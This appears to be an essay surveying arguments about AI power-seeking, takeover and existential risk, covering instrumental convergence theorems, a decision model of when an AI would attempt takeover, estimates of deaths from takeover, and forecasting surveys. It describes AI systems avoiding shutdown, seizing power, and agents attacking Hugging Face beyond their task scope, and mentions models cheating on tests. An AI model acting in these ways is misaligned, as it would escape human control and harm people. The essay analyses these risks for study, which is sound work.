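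For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, the result covers many settings where someone can shut the agent down. Suppose we keep the rules of Pac-Man but change what earns points. For most ways of giving out points, the best strategy avoids the ghosts, because a player who dies is stuck with one game-over screen forever.

A majority of the reassigned reward functions isn't a probability, because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, some of those functions may be likelier than others in practice, and designers usually try to specify a good one. The choice of measure therefore matters here too. The theorem is also limited to perfect strategies in finite, fully observable environments, and, as Turner later stressed, a trained network needn't have its reward as a goal.

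An agent that keeps its options open can be good for people. For example, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase immediately, since that would reduce its options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. But they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and an argument for catastrophe needs to show that it would.

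Power in this sense isn't always worth seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two actions, where one leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is best for only a third of random reward functions, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

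In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power, resources and technology would be useful to an AI that had them with the claim that pursuing them would be rational. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many projects, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he would rather have the time it would take. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

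One reply is that a superintelligence could get these things at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about its desires. This is a good point about effort or delay, but it's less convincing about the chance of failure, which should fall as the AI becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

Gallow then concedes a lot to the pessimist by supposing that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He still finds only three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. A bias can be very small. If the AI has ten options, one with an 11% chance of being chosen counts as favoured. He concludes that these biases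 at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even the bias towards preserving desires. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Results like these can depend on whether we compare whole plans or the steps in them. Suppose a thousand plans are equally likely to be best for an AI, and 900 of them begin with building better computers. There is then a 90% chance that the AI will start by building better computers, even though no single plan is favoured.

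Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a third claim to Gallow's two. An argument for catastrophe needs many AIs to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want some power, but very few want to rule the world. Similarly, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

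The bank example is a good reply to anyone who infers a takeover from the usefulness of power alone. But Thorstad is restrained by human values that the AI in the argument may lack. He needs some reason to think that an AI whose values differ from ours would still have enough of them.

Thorstad argues that "misaligned" covers very small faults, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. An AI would accept the disempowerment of humanity only if it cared far too little about that outcome, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed everything. He thinks that no known example of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to this, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

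Thorstad also tried a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and explained why. The answer shows that the model understands what people would object to. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their work.

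### When a takeover is worth attempting

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility, and we know almost nothing about its final goals. If position A lets the agent do everything it could do from position B and more, the agent is more likely to choose A than B. If A extends its abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose A, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

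Most real choices involve giving up some abilities to gain others, so the best option depends on the agent's goals. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If it likes three outcomes and hates the fourth, ruling out the bad one guarantees success, while the second option succeeds only 5/6 of the time. If it likes just one outcome, the second option gives it a 1/2 chance and the first only 1/3. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose, unless we know more about their goals.

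The prediction is more reliable for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with that much power. In a world with many rivals, where a bid for power is risky and even the strongest agent can't control everything, convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do.

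A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the AI's chance of success. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed one 0, and let $v$ be what it expects if it doesn't try. Let $c$ be the cost of the attempt in its own eyes, including any reluctance to harm or overrule people, and $p$ its chance of success. Then it gains from trying only if

$$p > v + c$$

An AI with a 20% chance of taking over successfully won't try if it can get half of what it wants peacefully. With a 99.9% chance, an AI with no scruples will try unless it can peacefully get at least 99.9% of what a takeover would give it. A superintelligence might well have odds that high, and our safety would then depend on what it wants and how much it objects to taking power.

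Tarsney considers an AI that dislikes seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, we have no reason to think such a dislike is more likely than an attraction to power. But developers who train an AI to respect limits are trying to make the dislike more likely, and how well they succeed is an empirical question.

He also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If a group of friends would agree to any pizza that any of them suggested, each friend has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. A superintelligence that wanted the Earth's matter for its own projects would be competing with us in this way.

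### AIs that want little, defer or bargain

An AI that wants little, such as Gallow's milk-fetching machine, has a value of $v$ close to 1 because it can get nearly everything it wants without a takeover. But to prevent a catastrophe, every powerful AI would have to be like this, or the others would have to be able to restrain any exception, such as an AI that wants to cover the planet with factories.

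Deference works through $c$. An AI that objects strongly to overruling people may not attempt a takeover even when it would succeed, and may let people correct it and switch it off. It could do this without sharing many human values. But the AI has to remain deferential even when it is good at getting around obstacles, and OpenAI struggled in 2026 to train a model that was both persistent and willing to stay within its limits.

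People could also offer an AI resources in return for cooperation, which raises $v$. Such deals should be easiest with an impatient AI, since a takeover takes time. They are less dependable once the AI no longer needs anything from people, because then only its own values or another powerful party would make it keep its word.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with countries. A country that seeks power doesn't necessarily wipe out its rivals, because it may put a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison supports the idea that even a little concern for others can be enough to prevent catastrophe, though countries also hold back because their rivals can retaliate or trade with them.

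### What a little concern would buy

A tiny amount of concern for people might be enough to keep them alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, estimates how many would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, though he describes the piece as low-effort and very speculative.

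He considers three ways people might die. The AIs could kill them to make the takeover easier, as a side effect of rapid industrial growth, or because they want people dead. He estimates that industrial growth is the largest risk, with a 15% chance of causing extinction. AIs that didn't care about people at all might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But sparing people would probably delay this growth by less than a month, and he thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

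Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive and an 80% chance that a small motivation would be enough, for a combined chance of about 70%. The motivation could be the AIs' own concern for people or the prospect of a reward from others, such as aliens, for sparing us. After discussion in the comments, he gave about a 35% chance that the AIs themselves would care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. His original estimate therefore depended heavily on the possibility that others would reward the AIs.

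Commenters objected that an AI could care slightly about people without giving them any resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI could always find something it would rather do with one. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a small *fraction* of one's resources, however rich one is. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

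A commenter called respect for the preferences of existing agents "a very narrow target in mind-space", and said that if an AI had a decent chance of having it, we would have nearly solved alignment. Greenblatt answered that humans have some of this respect even though the target is narrow, and that AIs are reasonably likely to pick up a little of it by default. The commenter thought he was generalising from one example. On the commenter's view, expecting an AI to share a particular human value privileges a hypothesis unless we can explain how the AI would get that value.

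Other replies raised familiar questions, such as whether the range of possible minds is evidence about which minds are probable, and how well developers understand what they build. Training on human writing at least partly explains why an AI might respect people's wishes, since that writing is full of people respecting one another's. But later training on reward could weaken whatever respect the AI had learned.

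An AI's slight concern for people would protect them much less during the takeover itself. Commenters argued that an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have the most reason to kill people, because they could still launch missiles or build a rival AI. Greenblatt pointed out that successful coups often involve surprisingly little bloodshed, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response while the AI was still gaining power. His critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI would not. A reply under *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%.

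A takeover that people survive can still be an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction. In Greenblatt's scenario people have already lost power, and he expects the future to be much less good even if they survive. An AI that keeps us in a comfortable shelter while it uses the rest of the planet doesn't have human-compatible goals, even though it has spared our lives. The dispute over whether an AI would care slightly about people is mostly about how many would die, so a low estimate of deaths is no reason to expect humanity to stay in charge.

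### Near misses

An AI with values closer to ours won't always lead to a better outcome. A paperclip maximizer may kill people for their atoms, but it has no interest in making them suffer. An AI that cares about people in the wrong way might want them to suffer, as some humans do.

Suppose an AI with random goals has a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of letting people thrive. Suppose also that a more human-like AI has a 90% chance of letting them thrive, a 9% chance of killing them and a 1% chance of torturing them. If thriving is worth 1, death 0 and torture $-T$, the expected values are 0.01 for the first AI and $0.9 - 0.01T$ for the second. The human-like AI is the worse bet only if torture is more than 89 times as bad as thriving is good. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most could easily accept a ratio that high, while others would find the human-like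 AI clearly better.

The figures are invented, but the possibility isn't far-fetched. Humans are prominent in training data, so Greenblatt accepts that an AI could end up with specific, unwelcome preferences about us, such as wanting to rewire people until they approve of it. He considers this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on such a narrow preference might drop it. Fine-tuning on insecure code has already made models act like villains from human stories, and a machine with no connection to human values would have no reason to act that way.

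## How starting assumptions change estimates of existential risk

People can agree about all the evidence on AI and still give very different estimates of the chance that it will kill or disempower everyone, because they start from different priors. Suppose researchers learn something about an AI that is 100 times more probable if the AI is safe than if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, everyone should multiply their odds that it is safe by 100. The table shows the result for three people with different starting odds, and what stronger evidence would do.

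| Starting odds of safety | Starting probability | After evidence of 100 to 1 | After 10,000 to 1 | After 1,000,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 1:1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1:1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

After evidence favouring safety by 100 to 1, the first person puts the danger at 1%, the second at 91% and the third at 99.99%, and none of them has made a mistake. The third person would need evidence of about 100 million to one in total to become 99% confident of safety. Evidence that strong is rare. On the guesses above, even the attack on Hugging Face favours a proxy goal over the intended one by only about 30 to 1.

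### Why extreme priors can lead to moderate estimates

In the 2026 LessWrong thread about choosing a measure, a commenter described people who start at even odds that a superintelligence will kill us. They think training from human feedback raises the chance of safety to 95%, and that monitoring and other safeguards raise it to 99%. The odds of safety go from 1:1 to 19:1 to 99:1, so in their view the training multiplies the odds by 19 and the safeguards multiply them by about 5. The commenter instead started with a chance of around one in 10^9999 that a random superintelligent network is friendly, but still ended up near 50%.

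Raising that probability to 20%, the commenter's figure after pretraining, means multiplying it by about 10^9998, and nobody has measured an effect anything like that large. The 20% is an average over very different possibilities, from pretraining that leaves a friendly AI almost impossible to pretraining that makes one almost certain. It mostly reflects uncertainty about how training works. The tiny starting probability hardly affects it, just as the size of $\varepsilon$ hardly mattered in the earlier formula.

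The two starting points also apply to different systems. The commenter's tiny probability is for a network that nobody trained, while people who start at even odds are usually thinking of the AI that a company will build. The commenter and these people could agree about both systems and still appear to have very different priors.

### Counting the same training evidence twice

That difference makes it easy to count evidence about training twice. Suppose the odds that a random network is safe are 1 to 1,000, and that training on human writing multiplies those odds by 100. The odds become 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of safety. Someone might start at 1 to 10 because developers train AIs on human writing, then multiply by 100 for the same training. Counting the training twice gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%.

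Pessimists can make the same mistake. If they set the odds at 1 to 10 partly because models have cheated on tests, and then divide those odds by ten for the same reason, their estimate falls from 9% to 1%.

Different pieces of evidence can overlap too. Let $S$ mean that the AI is safe and $D$ that it is dangerous. For two findings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the rule is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid S)}{P(E_1 \mid D)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid S, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid D, E_1)}$$

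The last ratio is conditional on the first finding. Taken alone, a clean safety audit and a year of friendly conversations might each favour safety by 10 to 1. But if every system that passes the audit also talks pleasantly, whether it is safe or not, the conversations add no further evidence, and the combined ratio is 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

### Forecasters who spent eight weeks disagreeing

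From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, made forecasts and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, which includes disasters short of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe.

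These figures are dated, since the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT. In one of its shorter-term forecasts, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both groups predicted too late a date, and the superforecasters were further off.

FRI then tried to find out why the groups disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from April and May 2023 with 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. The median sceptic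 spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they had to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of an AI wouldn't count.

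The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to new government and public attention to AI risk. Moving from 0.12% to 20% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so neither seems to have misunderstood the other.

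### How little the next few years would settle

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

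One participant, a sceptic given the alias Flint, would put the risk of catastrophe at 1.3% if METR found these abilities and 1.1% if it didn't. Another, given the alias Riley, started at 30% and would go to 35% or 24%. By Bayes' rule, these estimates imply that Flint thinks the finding is about 1.2 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while Riley's ratio is about 1.3. So they nearly agree about how strong the evidence would be, but the finding would leave them almost as far apart as before. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

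On other questions, people disagreed about whether the same evidence would raise or lower the risk. Suppose that by 2030 a leading model shows that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period in order to gain power. The median sceptic on this question would raise the risk from 0.20% to 0.22%, but the median concerned participant would lower it from 21% to 18%. Some concerned participants gave a similar answer to the METR question, explaining that an alarming result would push governments to act or would show that the tests work. Of the 22 forecasters, ten thought economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would be neither.

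These answers are predictions about how people would change their minds, and people are bad at predicting that. Concerned participants often said that new policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, but several then lowered them because of the political response to GPT-4. The same group's answers to a question about AIs killing increasing numbers of people changed a lot when they spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and nobody in the study had seen AI agents break into a real company, so the same people might well give different numbers now.

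### Base rates and extraordinary claims

A base rate is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases, which forecasters call a reference class. The sceptics mostly started from the observation that the world changes slowly and that humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. Applying the formula that Huemer used for honey badgers to 3,000 centuries without extinction gives a 1 in 3,002 chance of extinction in the next century, or about 0.03%. Although this long record is good evidence about the risk from volcanoes, it is poor evidence about the risk from superintelligence, because none of those centuries contained a machine more intelligent than people.

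The concerned group used a different reference class, the arrival of a more intelligent species. Less intelligent species often die out when this happens, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. This class also has faults, since those mammals didn't design the humans who hunted them. A sceptic known as Blake added that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to exterminate them all. Forecasters can at least look up evidence on this class, and one concerned participant lowered a forecast after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct.

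A person who can't choose between the classes can give some weight to both. If the second class implies a risk of 33% and each class gets half the weight, the average is about 17%, and it would barely change if the first class implied a risk of one in a billion. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an older essay for a forecasting contest, objects that averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates estimated the risk at about 1.6% and thought we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. That may be true, but someone who has to decide on a precaution before finding out which world this is should still use the average. The most useful lesson from the conflict, drawn by a concerned participant, is that people should doubt any extremely confident starting point.

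Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary: that AI will kill a species that has survived so much, or that people will go on living alongside something more intelligent than they are. They were repeating the 2010 disagreement about the Scary Idea, though more carefully and with a moderator. The sceptics also had their own counting argument, that an AI could have a huge number of goals and wiping out humanity would help with only a small portion of them. The concerned group replied that it would help with most goals, because people use resources and might get in the way.

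As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start with identical priors and have common knowledge of one another's current beliefs and rationality. The forecasters knew one another's numbers but still disagreed, because their priors differed and they didn't fully trust each other's reasoning. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. Whether alignment researchers would change their minds was the second most informative question for the concerned group, but such a change would give the median sceptic no information.

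Some of the gap comes from the 2100 deadline. In both groups, the median estimate was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by then. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing. Many of the sceptics were therefore predicting only that things wouldn't go terribly wrong by 2100, not that they would go well.

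### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI risk often measure different things, even when their figures look comparable. Comparisons published in 2026 still rely on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, the same as Carlsmith's first estimate for 2070. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. The question had no deadline and combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely the researchers thought each one was separately.

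Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked the same question of 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. The models' agreement carries less weight because they learned from overlapping text that probably included the expert surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating the models' 10% as separate evidence would therefore count those surveys twice.

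The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40–60% band to a similar question before the event. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference from the researchers' survey, although the organisers had also added a qualification about "unimpeded" development to the question, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey.

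| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
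| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

Estimates from well-known individuals are no easier to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to over 95% for Yudkowsky and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Amodei's estimate, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was for the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include many events that people would survive.

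### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no good reference class. An astronomer can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has a theory like that for the development and control of AI. The third way is to appeal to personal judgement, but forecasters' judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph.

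A good track record doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who knows it too but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. To be reasonably sure of telling the two apart by their scores, you would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. This is a strong reason not to trust anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million. It's less relevant to the concerned group's 20%. Somebody who gave 20% to ordinary events that almost never happened would soon be found out, but a 20% estimate of existential risk can't be checked this way because there are no similar events to compare it with.

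They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They admit there may also be reasons for underestimates, but leave these aside because the people using the estimates are the ones who want to restrict AI. They think a liberal government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

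Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. One reader asked whether the uncertainty about unprecedented events applies to this prediction too. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that restrictions are likely to increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader thought governments should also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

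Defenders of forecasting add that people who give up numbers fall back on words like "negligible" and "unlikely", which listeners interpret very differently. They also think a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions is useful evidence, since a person who keeps being surprised by AI progress may have a poor understanding of where it is heading. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as test results or effects on jobs. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether success at those forecasts would carry over to forecasting extinction.

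Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no clear baseline, a problem that better forecasters wouldn't fix. The risk from an asteroid is fairly clear if we ask what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it. We can't separate AI risk from prevention in the same way, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. An estimate of 5% might mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is extremely dangerous and people will probably respond well, and these two readings call for opposite policies.

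A government often needs to know only whether the risk is above some threshold. Under the assumptions used earlier, a one-year delay to AGI that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would save lives only if the risk was above 7.5%. The concerned group's median is well above that and the sceptics' is far below, so the unreliability of the numbers is a serious obstacle for this decision. But both medians are high enough to justify a precaution that is worth taking at a risk of 0.01%. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity are both "too damn high" and should therefore lead to the same policy.

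### From "we do not know" to a conclusion

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticises the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing this way about AI. He says that people had long reasoned the same way about timelines, and that AI then advanced faster after 2017 than most of them expected. He points out that not knowing when something will happen doesn't rule out its happening soon.

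Complete ignorance about what an AI will want doesn't support predicting either that it will kill us or that we will be fine. Most people who make either prediction are also assuming something else, and they need to defend that assumption. Someone who says AI will be fine may be thinking of earlier technologies, most of which left people better off, but a critic can ask whether AI belongs in that reference class. Someone who says AI will kill us may be assuming that nearly all the goals it could have are fatal to people. That is a claim about proportions, so it can't follow from knowing nothing, and the sceptics in FRI's study made the opposite claim with about as much support.

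Nobody would call a flight with a 10% chance of crashing "fine". Reassurance therefore requires a very high probability of safety, while a modest probability of disaster is enough to justify alarm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 journal article, argues for this reason that the bar for taking an extinction-level risk seriously should be low. It criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing the worries of leading AI scientists without comparable expertise on the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions, but a government can investigate a risk or prepare for it without restricting anyone.

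Even a low threshold for taking a risk seriously has to exclude some proposed risks. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* rejects the claim that an experiment is safe enough because its risk is no worse than natural ones, but it also warns against being paralyzed by every new idea about how the world might end. It says that before we let large stakes sway us, we need to be confident of at least a lower bound on the probability and to have looked for other dangers that deserve as much attention.
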